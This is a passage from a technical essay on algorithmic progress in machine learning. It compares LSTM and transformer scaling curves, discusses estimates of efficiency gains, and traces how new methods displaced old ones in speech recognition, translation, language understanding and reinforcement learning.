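With these rounded figures, the crossing formula gives a C* near 10¹³ FLOP, a thousand times below the smallest budget in the fit. A modern laptop can do that much computation in a few minutes. So Gundlach and colleagues found that the transformer led at every budget they fitted, and that its lead widened as budgets grew. On their curves, budgets were already far past the crossing when the transformer appeared in 2017. Budgets growing 4.1-fold a year take about three years to grow 77-fold, so switching to the transformer would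 have put the record about three years ahead of the LSTM trend. That is similar to the lower estimates for AlexNet.

The curves also bear on whether the LSTM is obsolete. They suggest that it is the worse method for predicting general web text at nearly every training compute budget anyone would use. They don't cover tasks with little data, or the compute needed to run a trained model.

Gundlach and colleagues extended the curves much further, to a typical large budget of 2023, 1.3 × 10²² FLOP. They estimated that algorithms had made training about 3,360 times more efficient since LSTMs. The total has three parts:

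- 352 times from replacing LSTMs with transformers
- 3.7 times from a better division of the budget between parameters and data
- 2.6 times from everything else they counted, including an estimate from other studies for networks that use only some of their parameters on each token

In 2020, Kaplan and colleagues at OpenAI advised developers to use most of a larger computing budget for more parameters. Under their rule, a developer with 100 times the compute would train a model about 29 times larger on only 3.5 times as much text. In 2022, Hoffmann and colleagues at DeepMind corrected the rule, finding that model size and the amount of text should grow about equally, by a factor of ten each in this example. On Gundlach and colleagues' formula, the correction makes almost no difference near 10¹⁹ FLOP and becomes valuable only at larger budgets, so the old advice did little harm at first.

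The transformer and the corrected rule together make up 88% of the total gain, and the transformer alone makes up 72%. These shares are measured in logarithms because the gains multiply. This looks more like the history the 2022 safety researchers described, a few big replacements with many minor refinements between them, than a steady stream of equally useful ideas.

The size of the retro transformer's compute advantage over the LSTM depends heavily on which of them is trained on the 2023 budget. On the rounded fits, an LSTM would need about 1,400 times that budget to match a transformer trained on it. A transformer would need about 1/230 of that budget to match an LSTM trained on it.

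The choice of baseline matters even more. Gundlach and colleagues consider a series of ever larger transformers that all use the same improved design. Their efficiency grows by about 63% a year when measured against LSTMs, but is always twice as high when measured against ordinary transformers. People who use LSTMs as the baseline could therefore keep reporting rapid algorithmic progress for years without anyone finding a better algorithm.

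### Weak points in the comparison

The biggest problem is that the estimate extrapolates far beyond the experiments, which used models of under 30 million parameters, while GPT-3, from 2020, has 175 billion. Anson Ho, whose own estimate of algorithmic progress appears below, wrote in Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* that the study involved "heroically extrapolating out five orders of magnitude". Gundlach and colleagues tested the effect of making the difference between the LSTM's exponent and the transformer's 25% larger or smaller. The total gain ranged from 485 to 35,860 times if they kept the measured losses at 10¹⁶ FLOP fixed, and from 17 to 2.16 million times if they kept the constants fixed instead. An earlier version of their paper gave 6,930 times, about double the current figure. The transformer and the corrected rule remained the main sources of progress in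 all of these tests, so that conclusion is much firmer than the estimate of the total gain.

The test may also have been unfair to the LSTM. The LSTM had only one layer, but when Gundlach and colleagues tried two, the results were worse at every size and the curve was flatter. They left out dropout, a common safeguard in which training randomly switches off some units, because the LSTM did better without it. Their choice to adjust the LSTM using stretches of only 32 tokens at a time is harder to defend, since the transformer learned from 128. This could have hurt a network whose purpose is to remember earlier text. But 128 tokens is also very short by modern standards, and transformers tend to do especially well on long texts, so the test may have understated the transformer's lead too.

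A more general concern is that extensive tuning at every size might improve the LSTM's curve, as Gundlach and colleagues accept. They found very little research on how to scale LSTMs, while many groups spent years learning how to scale transformers. Few people have a reason to do the tuning that LSTMs would need. An old one-layer LSTM also does not represent every recurrent network. In *Olmo Hybrid*, Merrill, Li and colleagues (2026) matched a comparable transformer's loss with 35% fewer training tokens by mixing newer recurrent layers with transformer layers.

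Other studies disagree about whether changing the method changes the exponent. Gundlach and colleagues cite Hestness and colleagues (2017) and Bansal and colleagues (2022), who found that the exponent differed little between network designs. *Logarithmic-time Schedules for Scaling Language Models with Momentum* (2026) reports nearly identical exponents of between 0.029 and 0.030 at large scale for different optimisers (the procedures that adjust parameters during training). If this were generally true, new methods would shift the curve without changing its slope, and growing budgets would never change which method was best.

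However, Droppo and Elibol found in 2021 that transformers had steeper scaling curves than LSTMs on speech sounds, and Kaplan and colleagues found that transformers made better use of extra parameters on text. Gundlach and colleagues tested the same two kinds of network, so the studies conflict less than they seem to. Most changes in method probably don't change the slope, but the move from LSTMs to transformers may be an exception.

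Chen, Vegesna and colleagues (2026) report a newer exception, tested at a much larger scale, in *How Model Growth, Recursion, and Boundary Operators Influence Scaling Exponents*. They started training a transformer with fewer layers and added more partway through. They worked out a separate recipe for each design, including how its settings should change with size. They think earlier studies missed differences in exponents because those studies didn't do this.

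Their growing transformer needed 1.55 times less compute to match an ordinary one at 10²⁰ FLOP, and the gain rose with the budget. They then trained a model with 7.4 billion parameters, using eight times the largest compute budget they had used to fit their curve, and its loss matched the curve's prediction. The gain at that budget was 1.8 times, and they project 2.7 times at 10²⁵ FLOP.

This is strong evidence that slopes can differ, because the prediction came before the test. But the effect is modest, since by their figures a budget 100 times larger increases the gain by about a quarter. On Gundlach and colleagues' curves, the same increase in budget more than triples the transformer's advantage over the LSTM. An improvement like growing layers would probably spread through existing systems without making knowledge of transformers useless.

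The gain from using a mixture of experts may also grow with the computing budget. A mixture of experts is a network divided into many parts, with only a few active for each token. Gundlach and colleagues counted this as a constant gain of about two times, but Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* (2026) cites two studies in which the gain grows with the budget. One study estimated a gain of 7 times at 10²² FLOP, and the other estimated 20 times at only 10²⁰ FLOP. These estimates disagree too much for either to be reliable, but both studies suggest that Gundlach and colleagues missed a scale-dependent improvement.

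### The 22,000-fold estimate

Before these experiments, the best-known measure of algorithmic progress in language models came from records of past models. In *Algorithmic progress in language models*, Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues (2024) collected the scores of 231 models on three standard collections of text, along with each model's size, amount of training data and date. They fitted a scaling law in which parameters and training tokens each become more effective by a constant percentage every year. They estimated that the compute needed to reach a given score halved about every eight months between 2012 and 2023.

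Ho and colleagues first gave a 95% interval of 5 to 14 months, then widened it in the conference version to a 90% interval of 2 to 22 months. Whitfill later found a bug in the code, but fixing it hardly changed the result.

The figure of 22,000 comes from extending the eight-month trend over 2014 to 2023. People who repeat it usually leave out the warnings that came with it. Ho and colleagues called the extrapolation naive and did not observe a gain of even 10,000 times anywhere in their data. They also warned that the value of an improvement could depend on the size of the computing budget, noting that older designs such as the LSTM can be more efficient than the transformer at small scales.

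Ho and colleagues also estimated the transformer's contribution separately and got a gain of 7.2 times, with an interval of 3.3 to 45.7. One reason this is so much lower than 77 or 352 is that their model gave transformers and older networks the same exponents. If the transformer's advantage grows with the budget, most of that growth has to be counted as progress over time, because the model has no other term that could account for it.

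*The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*, a blog post revised in February 2026, gives an example in which the field switches to transformers in 2018 and then invents nothing more until 2025, while budgets keep growing. If the transformer's advantage over the LSTM becomes ten times larger over those seven years, a calculation like Ho and colleagues' would show algorithms improving by about 39% a year, even though all of that progress would come from the 2018 switch.

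This is how Gundlach and colleagues explain most of the 22,000-fold gain in efficiency. Their own figure of 3,360 is lower by a factor of 6.5, and they think the gap could come from better data, better ways of splitting text into tokens, errors in their slopes, or many small improvements they didn't test. For a small computing budget of 10¹⁶ FLOP, they estimate that algorithms may have become only 20 times more efficient over the period, less than the 32-fold gain that doubling chip performance every two years would give in a decade.

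Whitfill (2025), in *Note on Selection Bias in Observational Estimates of Algorithmic Progress*, raised a separate objection. Ho and colleagues assumed that every laboratory had equally good algorithms in any given year, but laboratories choose their budgets after seeing how well their algorithms work. If those with better algorithms used less data, the calculation would underestimate the value of data and overestimate progress over time. If they used more data, the errors would be reversed. In Whitfill's simulations, true progress of 45% a year could appear as 16.5% or as 93%.

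Whitfill also noticed that Ho and colleagues' exponent for data was about 0.04, while controlled experiments give about 0.37. Their formula divides the yearly improvement by this exponent, so their rate of progress could be nine times too high. Taken literally, the correction would lengthen the eight-month halving time to six years and reduce the factor of 22,000 to about three. Whitfill called this very much a first-pass argument. Part of the difference in exponents must arise because Ho and colleagues' preferred model has no floor on the loss, and a curve without a floor has to be flatter to fit the same losses. Ho nevertheless called the objection "potentially quite a devastating rebuttal". It seems best to treat 22,000 as a rough extrapolation that shouldn't be used for small models.

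Later work on records of past models hasn't settled whether progress depends on the size of the computing budget. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) had too little data to check and assumed that it didn't.

Better data could explain some of what looks like better algorithms. Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly data*, combined model designs and public text collections from different years and scored the results on ten fairly easy benchmarks. At 10¹⁹ FLOP, moving from the 2019 data to the 2025 data gave a 12.0-fold gain, compared with 3.7-fold for the newer design. All of the designs were transformers, so the results are not evidence against the importance of the earlier switch from LSTMs, but they are consistent with design changes having mattered less since then. Patel and Han warn that careful selection of text may help small models more than large ones.

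### The Bitter Lesson as a claim about slopes

Sutton's *The Bitter Lesson* gives the general argument for expecting the best method to change as computing budgets grow. He argues that building in human knowledge helps at first, but that progress later stalls and general methods overtake those that rely on it. He names search and learning as the two kinds of method that can keep using more computation. In chess, one of his examples, researchers had tried to build in human understanding of the game, but the program that beat world champion Garry Kasparov in 1997 relied on massive search.

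A method with built-in knowledge has a scaling curve with a low constant and a small exponent, so it starts out better but improves more slowly than a general method, which has a high constant and a large exponent. If budgets grow forever, the general method must eventually win. But the essay doesn't give the exponents, so we can't tell from it when the curves will cross, and errors in estimating the exponents could move the date by a decade or more. Built-in knowledge could therefore be the right choice for a researcher's whole career, even if the general method wins later.

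The roboticist Rodney Brooks replied in *A Better Lesson* (2019) that successful learning systems still contain a lot of human design. His main example is convolutional networks, whose designers built in the idea that an object can appear anywhere in a picture. A network that had to learn this would need far more computation. On this view, people kept adding knowledge to their systems, but through the structure of the network instead of through rules.

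Gundlach and colleagues' results support part of this reply. The LSTM and the transformer are both general learning methods that kept improving with more compute, so Sutton's argument gives no reason to prefer either. Yet a human choice about how the network handles a sequence may have changed how quickly performance improved with compute. A method that makes good use of extra computation can also still be replaced, as the LSTM was by the transformer, which made better use of it.

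Data selection is a good test because people still apply a lot of judgement to it. Patel and Han's results show that it can be very valuable at small scale. However, *A Bitter Lesson for Data Filtering*, which Forethought cites, found that filtering helps on small budgets but that, with enough compute, the best policy is not to filter at all. If that holds for the largest models, growing budgets would bring back the older, simpler practice.

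Growing budgets may also influence which methods people invent. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) suggests that algorithms have favoured large training runs because researchers expected ever larger runs. If budgets had stayed fixed, researchers might have kept finding better ways to use small ones, as some university laboratories do today. One of the researchers behind *Revisiting algorithmic progress* wrote in a discussion of the study on the forum LessWrong that techniques for large models often do worse than older methods when scaled down, and that there is little drive to make algorithms work well on small budgets. A small-budget method may therefore look worse than it needs to because few people work on it.

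A laboratory that tests new ideas only on small models may reject a method that would overtake the old one with more compute, or adopt one whose advantage would disappear. Epoch AI's *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities* reports that the largest past advances needed a lot of compute to develop and validate. Alex Paino, who helped train OpenAI's GPT-4.5, said that many ideas "look good at small scale, but don't look good at large scale". Testing methods at several budgets and comparing how quickly they improve as compute grows is safer than comparing single scores, though it costs more and favours laboratories that can already afford large experiments.

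## How replacement unfolded in speech, translation, language understanding and reinforcement learning

Scaling curves compare whole methods, but engineers can replace one part of a working system and keep the rest. Much of the change in speech recognition happened this way.

### Speech recognition

From the 1980s until about 2010, most speech recognisers relied on a hidden Markov model. It treats speech as a chain of short sound states that the program can't observe directly. The recogniser cuts a recording into about a hundred frames a second and looks for the words W that best account for the frames X:

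best W = the W with the largest p(X | W) · p(W)

A language model, at that time a table of how often words followed one another, supplied p(W), and a pronunciation dictionary spelled out each word as a series of states. The recogniser computed p(X | W) from how likely each frame was in each state. It calculated that likelihood with a Gaussian mixture, a sum of bell curves that described what the state usually sounded like.

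Researchers score speech recognisers by word error rate, the number of wrong, missing and extra words divided by the number of words spoken. A program that transcribes "turn the lights off" as "turn lights of" makes two errors in four words, an error rate of 50%.

A neural network can do the Gaussian mixture's job without any change to the rest of the system. It learns to guess the state s from the frame x, and Bayes' rule turns the guess round into the quantity that the hidden Markov model needs:

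p(x | s) is proportional to p(s | x) / p(s)

Hervé Bourlard and Nelson Morgan worked this out around 1990, but the small networks of the time never displaced well-tuned mixtures. Geoffrey Hinton's group in Toronto got good results with deeper networks on a small benchmark in 2009. Two years later Frank Seide and colleagues at Microsoft tried the idea on telephone conversations and cut the word error rate by a third. In 2012 Hinton and researchers from Microsoft, Google and IBM combined their comparisons. The table gives three of them, and every system in it uses a hidden Markov model.

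| Recordings | Hours of training speech | Errors with Gaussian mixtures | Errors with a neural network |
|---|---|---|---|
| Telephone conversations | 309 | 27.4% | 18.5% |
| Broadcast news | 50 | 18.8% | 17.5% |
| YouTube videos | 1,400 | 52.3% | 47.6% |

People usually quote the first row. In the other two, the network reduced errors by only 7% and 9%. It still made fewer errors in all three, and on the telephone calls a Gaussian-mixture system needed about 2,000 hours of speech to do as well as the network did with 309.

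The hidden Markov model, the dictionary and the language model all stayed in use. Researchers even kept the Gaussian mixtures for a while, to label each training frame with its state before training the network.

The next step was end-to-end recognition, in which a single network learns to turn sound directly into letters. At first it was clearly worse than the existing systems. In 2014 a network built by Alex Graves and Navdeep Jaitly, with neither a dictionary nor a language model, got 27.3% of words wrong on readings from the *Wall Street Journal*. Adding a conventional language model reduced this to 8.2%. In 2015 a Google end-to-end system that also used a language model had an error rate of 10.3% on voice searches, compared with 8.0% for the company's best hybrid of neural network and hidden Markov model. By the end of 2017, Google's end-to-end system, trained on 12,500 hours of speech,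 was ahead, with an error rate of 5.6% compared with the hybrid's 6.7%.

Replacement took longer on public data. In 2019 researchers in Aachen trained both kinds of system on 960 hours of audiobooks, and the hybrid's error rate was 15% lower on clean recordings and 40% lower on difficult ones. The hybrid's lead was larger when the systems were trained on only 100 hours. This looks like the crossing curves in the previous section, with hours of speech in place of training compute.

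In 2016 Microsoft announced that its recogniser had matched professional transcribers on telephone conversations, with 5.9% of words wrong. That system still used hidden Markov models. Deep learning did transform speech recognition, as the safety researchers said in 2022, but for about six years its best results came from systems that combined it with these older models.

Their other statement, that deep learning had essentially solved the problem, is truer of clear speech in well-supported languages than of everyday recordings. *Findings of the WMT25 General Machine Translation Shared Task* (Kocmi, Artemova and colleagues, 2025) describes a translation contest that included short YouTube clips. The organisers transcribed the clips with Whisper, an end-to-end recogniser that OpenAI released in 2022, and sometimes had to switch to an older version because the newer one invented text or left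 out punctuation. Speech was the hardest material to translate, and the organisers attributed this mainly to transcription errors.

### Machine translation

The WMT contest has compared translation systems every year since 2006. For its first decade, the leading method was phrase-based statistical translation. Such a system collects pairs of matching phrases from translated texts and estimates how often each phrase is translated as the other. To translate a sentence, it tries many combinations and orderings of phrases and keeps the one with the best total score, part of which comes from a language model. Researchers mostly measured quality with BLEU, a score from 0 to 100 based on how many short word sequences in the output also appear in a human translation.

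Neural networks also entered translation first as a component. In 2014 a team at the company BBN added a neural network's predictions to a strong statistical system for Arabic and gained three BLEU points. The same year, Ilya Sutskever and colleagues at Google published a complete neural translator. It scored 34.8 BLEU on English to French, against 33.3 for an ordinary phrase-based system. Using the network only to choose among 1,000 candidate translations from the phrase-based system raised the score to 36.5, higher than either method alone. The best statistical system at the time scored 37.0.

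Neural systems overtook phrase-based translation in 2016. Among WMT entries limited to the organisers' training data, the University of Edinburgh's neural systems were best or tied for best in seven of the eight translation directions they entered. That September, Google reported that its neural translator made 60% fewer errors than its phrase-based one, though on simple, isolated sentences. The main systems then stopped using phrase tables and separate programs for reordering words. Researchers continued to train systems on translated texts, score them with BLEU and compare them at WMT.

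In 2017 Philipp Koehn, one of the inventors of phrase-based translation, and Rebecca Knowles published a test of neural translation's remaining weaknesses. They trained neural and phrase-based systems to translate English into Spanish, using increasingly large portions of the same data.

| English words of training text | Phrase-based BLEU | Neural BLEU |
|---|---|---|
| 0.4 million | 16.4 | 1.6 |
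| 24.1 million | 24.7 | 25.7 |
| 385.7 million | 28.4 | 31.1 |

Koehn and Knowles's neural system gained about three points on average with each doubling of the data, and the phrase-based system gained about 1.2. The neural system was nearly useless with the smallest portion of the data, but it was ahead by the time the data reached 24 million words. The phrase-based system could also learn from untranslated Spanish text, which the neural system could not. With a large language model trained on such text, the phrase-based system scored 30.4 on the full data, only 0.7 points behind the neural system.

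They also found that the neural system did poorly on unfamiliar subject matter. After training on medical texts, it scored 3.9 on legal ones, while the phrase-based system scored 10.2. By the definition used here, phrase-based translation was not obsolete in 2017, because it still did better when training data were scarce or came from a different field than the text being translated.

The amount of data neural translation needed to overtake phrase-based translation depended on tuning. In 2019 Rico Sennrich and Biao Zhang showed that neural translators had been failing on small datasets partly because people gave them settings meant for large ones. With a smaller vocabulary and stronger safeguards against memorising, their neural system outperformed a phrase-based one when trained on only about 100,000 words of German–English text. Koehn and Knowles had tested the methods as people then used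 them, so their results understated how well neural translation could work with little data.

The second replacement began when general language models learned to translate without being built for it. The WMT organisers subtitled their 2023 report "LLMs Are Here But Not Quite There Yet". A year later, *Findings of the WMT24 General Machine Translation Shared Task* (Kocmi, Avramidis and colleagues, 2024) reported that Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a general-purpose model, had won in nine of 11 language pairs. In 2025 another such model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, beat all other systems in 14 language pairs. It used more computation than its rivals because it reasoned before answering. Translating the main test set with it cost about $251, compared with $32 for GPT-4.1.

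Human translations were among the best entries in seven of 11 language pairs in 2024 and six of 15 in 2025. The pairs were different and the organisers had chosen harder texts, so this isn't a clean trend. Progress has also been uneven across languages. In Icelandic, the human translation was the only top entry, 20 points out of 100 ahead of the best machine translation.

Nearly every outside team in 2025 used a language model, usually after further training on translations. Six teams still reported using the encoder–decoder design from 2014, some of them alongside a language model. Other techniques from earlier stages were more common. Sixteen teams created artificial training data, often by translating target-language text back into the source language. Eleven generated many candidate translations and kept the one most similar to the others, a method that statistical translation researchers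 introduced in 2004.

An entry in the 2026 contest also generates candidates and then chooses among them. In *UvA-MT's Participation in the WMT26 General Translation Shared Task* (Wu, Troshin and colleagues, 2026), language models write several versions of each translation, improving on them as they go, then compare them in pairs and select the one with the most votes. Language models now do both jobs, whereas in 2014 a neural network chose among candidates from a statistical system.

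In *Hy-MT3* (2026), Tencent tested its own translation models and many others on texts from the 2026 contest. Other language models graded the translations from 0 to 100.

| System | Score without reasoning | Score with reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash (general model) | 83.7 | 92.6 |
| Qwen3.8-Max (general model) | 86.9 | 91.3 |
| Kimi-K3.1-Pro (general model) | 85.9 | 89.5 |
| Hy-MT3-30B-A3B (language model trained further for translation) | 85.6 | not tested |
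| Microsoft Translator (commercial service) | 66.5 | – |
| iFlytek Translator (commercial service) | 60.3 | – |
| Volcano Translator (commercial service) | 51.5 | – |

The order at the top means little because the graders were DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash itself and an older Qwen model, and DeepSeek and Qwen came first and second. With a grader from OpenAI, the three general models were within half a point of one another with reasoning turned on. Automatic rankings can also differ from human judgments. In 2025, a small Tencent model came first in all but one language pair in the automatic rankings but did considerably worse when people judged it. The gap of 20 points or more between the leading language models and the commercial services is much harder to attribute to the grading, although it compares products rather than methods, since the services' designs aren't fully public.

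Scarce data can still change the usual ranking of translation systems, as it did in 2017. *Hy-MT3* also covers translation between Mandarin and five languages and dialects used in China, including Tibetan and Uyghur. On these translations, iFlytek's service scored 76.8, DeepSeek without reasoning scored 70.7, and the 31-billion-parameter version of Google's open model Gemma 4 scored 50.7. With reasoning, DeepSeek scored 92.2.

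For languages with even less text, teams combine old tools with new models. *BM25-Augmented Many-Shot Translation for Low-Resource North-Eastern Indian Languages* (2026) uses an old keyword-search formula to find similar sentences that people have already translated, and puts these into a language model's prompt. The same team had earlier made only modest gains by training a neural translator on artificial data. One Northern Sámi entry in the programme listed by Machine Translate's *WMT26* relies on dictionaries and hand-written rules, an approach older than statistical translation, and uses no machine learning.

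Researchers have also changed how they measure translation quality. Trained neural measures replaced BLEU, and language models are now replacing those neural measures. Cohere's *North Small Translate* (2026) reports that the earlier neural measures no longer agree well with human judgement. *Hy-MT3* reprints a comparison from the 2026 contest in which language models had an average agreement with people of about 0.83, compared with 0.75 for chrF, a simple count of shared letter sequences, and 0.68 for the neural measure xCOMET. If this holds up, chrF, which dates from 2015, has outlasted one of the neural measures meant to replace it.

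### Language understanding

Until 2018, most language tasks had their own network designs. A program that answered questions about a passage might use the same word vectors as one that picked out people's names, but researchers designed the layers above the vectors separately for each task.

In language understanding, there was a short mixed stage when researchers added new language models to existing systems without replacing their task-specific designs. In February 2018 the Allen Institute for AI released ELMo, an LSTM language model whose internal representations served as extra input to these systems. Adding ELMo raised one question-answering system's score on the SQuAD benchmark from 81.1 to 85.8 and improved results on five other tasks.

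In October 2018, BERT replaced most task-specific designs for language understanding with a single network. Google trained a transformer on 3.3 billion words by hiding 15% of the tokens and having the network predict them from the words on both sides. Researchers could then adapt the same network to most language understanding tasks by adding one small output layer and continuing to train the whole network on labelled examples, which is called fine-tuning.

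GLUE, a benchmark that combines nine language tasks, had appeared that April. Leaving out one troublesome task, the averages in Google's paper were:

| System | GLUE average |
|---|---|
| Best earlier systems for each task | 74.0 |
| OpenAI's GPT (June 2018) | 75.1 |
| BERT, same size as GPT | 79.6 |
| BERT, larger version | 82.1 |

BERT beat GPT by seven points on GLUE. About 4.5 of those points came without a larger network, mostly because BERT could use the words on both sides of a gap, while GPT only read from left to right. GLUE can't show whether this was a score jump in the strict sense, because the benchmark was six months old and had no earlier trend to compare with. On SQuAD, which dated from 2016, BERT beat the previous best system by only 1.5 points.

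The gains were largest where labelled examples were few. On a GLUE task with about 2,500 training examples, in which the program decides whether one sentence follows from another, the score rose from 61.7 for the best earlier system to 70.1. On film-review sentiment, with 67,000 examples, it rose from 93.2 to 94.9. Training first on unlabelled text had reversed the pattern Koehn and Knowles found in translation a year earlier, where scarce data was the neural method's main weakness.

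Researchers reformulated language tasks to get the most out of such models. *Paradigm Shift in Natural Language Processing* (Sun, Liu and colleagues, 2021) sorts these tasks into seven formats and shows how they moved from one format to another. For example, deciding whether one sentence follows from another used to require a network that encoded both sentences and compared them. With BERT, researchers could join the sentences into one text and classify it. Later methods put a blank between the sentences and had the model predict whether "yes", "no" or "maybe" belonged there.

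Methods for finding names in text changed in a similar way. The older method labelled each word as part of a name or not. A question-answering model can be given the question "Which people does the text mention?" and mark the answers in the passage. A model that generates text can write out the names with their types. For a restaurant review such as "The soup was cold but the staff were kind", it might write "soup, cold, negative; staff, kind, positive", doing the work of several separate systems for finding topics, opinions and moods.

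Several examples in Sun and colleagues' table are older than BERT. Researchers were already treating grammatical analysis as translation in 2015 and fact extraction as question answering in 2017. Pretrained models made this approach succeed much more often.

Prompting, which means describing a task in words or giving a few examples without retraining the model, did not immediately replace fine-tuning. In 2020, GPT-3 scored 71.8 on SuperGLUE, a harder successor to GLUE, with 32 examples per task. A fine-tuned BERT scored 69.0 with about one five-hundredth of the parameters, and the best fine-tuned system scored 89.0, so anyone with enough labelled data had good reason to keep fine-tuning.

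In *What We Talk About When We Talk About LMs*, Zhu and Rzeszotarski (2024) counted mentions of models in 7,650 papers from ten major language conferences. Between late 2020 and late 2023, BERT and the models built on it fell from 55% of all mentions to 25%. The GPT family rose from 5% to 30%, and recurrent networks dropped from 20% to 2%.

These figures allow a rough test of the 2022 statement that pre-BERT techniques had become almost entirely irrelevant. Two years after BERT appeared, recurrent networks still accounted for a fifth of the mentions, so their decline took longer than the word "tsunami" suggests. By 2023 the statement was close to true for whole systems. A mention can be a criticism or a baseline in a comparison, so actual use may have fallen sooner.

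New systems reused techniques from the ones they replaced. Attention, the central calculation in the transformer, came from neural translation in 2014. BERT and GPT-3 both split rare words into pieces, a technique that came from earlier work on speech and translation. Many of the old tasks and datasets also stayed in use, often in a new format. Intermediate steps were more likely to become obsolete. Earlier systems often began by finding the grammatical structure of a sentence and passing it to other programs, but a model that learns to go directly from text to answer has little need for this.

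Zhu and Rzeszotarski also found that replacement depended on how researchers used language models. In the quarter of papers that discussed language models most, the BERT family's share fell from 56% to 19%. In the quarter that mentioned them least, where a model is more often a tool for some other purpose, the family's share stayed above 40% and rose by about three points. They conclude that researchers in this second group weren't simply following the same trend with a delay.

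### Reinforcement learning

The safety researchers forecast in 2022 that reinforcement learning would be next, and they were only partly right. Large models transformed the field within three years, but its central algorithms remained in use.

The standard algorithm for many problems was, and in altered forms still is, proximal policy optimisation (PPO), which OpenAI published in 2017. The program tries out actions, and training makes those that turned out better than expected more likely. For each action, PPO maximises

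min(ρ·A, clip(ρ, 1 − ε, 1 + ε)·A)

Here the advantage A is how much better the result was than expected, and ρ is the action's new probability divided by its old one. The clip function keeps ρ between 1 − ε and 1 + ε, with ε usually around 0.2, so a single lucky result can't change the program's behaviour much.

Reinforcement learning can be applied to a language model by treating each token it writes as an action. Early in 2022 OpenAI used PPO to train InstructGPT, a version of GPT-3, to write answers that people preferred. Raters preferred the answers of a 1.3-billion-parameter InstructGPT model to those of the original GPT-3, which was more than 100 times larger. Reinforcement learning was therefore already working on large models when the safety researchers made their forecast.

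Reasoning models made reinforcement learning much more important. In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek described R1-Zero, a model trained by reinforcement learning on problems with checkable answers, without first being shown worked solutions. Its score on AIME 2024, a demanding mathematics contest for American school students, rose from 15.6% to 71.0%.

The algorithm was a simplified PPO. Ordinary PPO trains a second network to estimate how good a result to expect. DeepSeek's version, group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), has the model answer the same question several times and uses the average as the expectation:

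Aᵢ = (rᵢ − average reward of the group) / standard deviation of the group

Suppose the model answers a question eight times and gets it right twice, with a reward of 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one. The average reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.43. Each correct answer has an advantage of +1.73 and each wrong one −0.58, so training makes the correct answers more likely. If all eight are wrong, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from the question.

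That last case explains why these old algorithms needed large models to do this. Reinforcement learning has nothing to reward if a model never solves a problem. A smaller model, with 32 billion parameters, scored 47.0% on AIME after DeepSeek gave it the same training, and 72.6% when DeepSeek instead trained it to imitate R1's written solutions. This supports the view of Ge and colleagues, described earlier, that reasoning multiplies the base model's abilities and can't replace them.

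Some of what the safety researchers expected did happen. They thought exponential decay, which gives less weight to distant rewards, was likely to disappear, and OpenAI trained InstructGPT without it. They thought the same of the assumption that only the present state matters. That assumption has formally survived, but a language model's state is the whole text so far, so the assumption no longer keeps earlier information from the program.

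Some reinforcement learning algorithms carried over to language models better than others. PPO and its relatives, which adjust the probabilities of actions directly, suit language models well. REINFORCE, a simpler algorithm of this kind from 1992, came back into use because starting from a pretrained model makes training stable enough to drop some of PPO's safeguards. Q-learning, which estimates the value of every possible action and which DeepMind used in its 2013 Atari-playing program, is used much less in language-model training.

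The bigger change was in the problems people worked on. Between 2013 and 2019, the field's best-known results came from programs that learned Atari games, Go, StarCraft II and Dota 2, mostly starting with little or no knowledge. Since 2024 they have come mainly from mathematics and programming, where a computer can check a language model's answers. Learning a game from scratch now gets less attention, but R1 did not bring it closer to being solved, and language models have not overtaken the older programs at it. Robotics is an exception to this shift, since engineers still use PPO to train walking robots in simulation.

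The advice that followed from the forecast, to prefer deep learning to reinforcement learning for safety work, has held up less well than the forecast. In 2017 Paul Christiano and colleagues at OpenAI and DeepMind had trained simulated robots and Atari players using human comparisons between pairs of short video clips. A simulated figure learned to do a backflip from about 900 comparisons. OpenAI later applied the same procedure to language models, and it became the basis of InstructGPT. This safety research used the kind of toy problem that the safety researchers expected to become obsolete, yet it shaped how companies train nearly every chatbot.

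The reasoning models have in turn affected the other fields. In Tencent's translation test, reasoning first raised DeepSeek's score by nine points, Qwen's by four and a half and Kimi's by nearly four. With OpenAI's grader, the gains were between 1.4 and 4.3 points. They aren't due to reinforcement learning alone, because a reasoning model also does more computation for each answer. Related methods now help older designs too. A paper in the *Proceedings of the Tenth Conference on Machine Translation* applies to neural translation a method descended from learning from human preferences.

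### How long each replacement took

Each interval in the table runs from the new method's first strong result to when it took the lead on an important benchmark or task.

| Replacement | First strong result | Change of leader | Mixed stage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gaussian mixtures by neural networks, in speech | 2009 | 2011 | The result was itself a mixture, with a hidden Markov model |
| Hybrid speech recognisers by end-to-end ones | 2014 | 2017 at Google, later on public data | End-to-end networks with a separate language model |
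| Phrase-based translation by neural | 2014 | 2016 | Neural scores inside phrase-based systems |
| Neural translation by general language models | 2023 | 2024 | Both kinds together in some entries, still in 2025 |
| Task-specific language systems by BERT | February 2018 | October 2018 | ELMo as an input to the old systems |
| Reinforcement learning algorithms | – | None | Old algorithms applied to language models |

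How long each replacement took depends on the starting date. The first replacement in speech took about 20 years instead of two if counted from Bourlard and Morgan's work around 1990. The shift to neural translation would also look slower if counted from the encoder–decoder networks of 1997.

In every field, a stage that mixed old and new methods came before or alongside the replacement, so people had some warning, though its usefulness varied a great deal. For most of a decade, speech researchers could benefit from knowing both hidden Markov models and neural networks. Language researchers had only eight months between ELMo and BERT, less time than many doctoral students spend on one project. This fits the memories of abandoned work that Quanta Magazine collected.

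Replacing part of a system could also reduce errors more than replacing all of it. In telephone speech recognition, changing one component removed a third of the errors. Six years later, replacing the whole pipeline at Google removed about a sixth. Judged by error rates alone, the first change looks more revolutionary, even though it kept most of the old system.

New methods took over faster in language understanding than in speech recognition, probably in part because researchers could get access to them more easily. Google released BERT's trained parameters within weeks of the paper, and a researcher could adapt them to a new task in a few hours on one graphics processor. The end-to-end speech recogniser that overtook Google's hybrid system was trained on 12,500 hours of the company's own recordings, which universities could not download.

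## How fast papers, competitors and careers move to the new method

BERT took the lead in language understanding within months of ELMo, but that doesn't show how many people had switched to it. Adoption has to be measured separately, and people who study older industries have a standard curve for this.

### The Fisher–Pry curve

In 1971 John Fisher and Robert Pry, researchers at General Electric, described how one technology takes a market from another. If f is the new technology's share and the old one has the rest, then

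ln(f / (1 − f)) = k(t − t₀)

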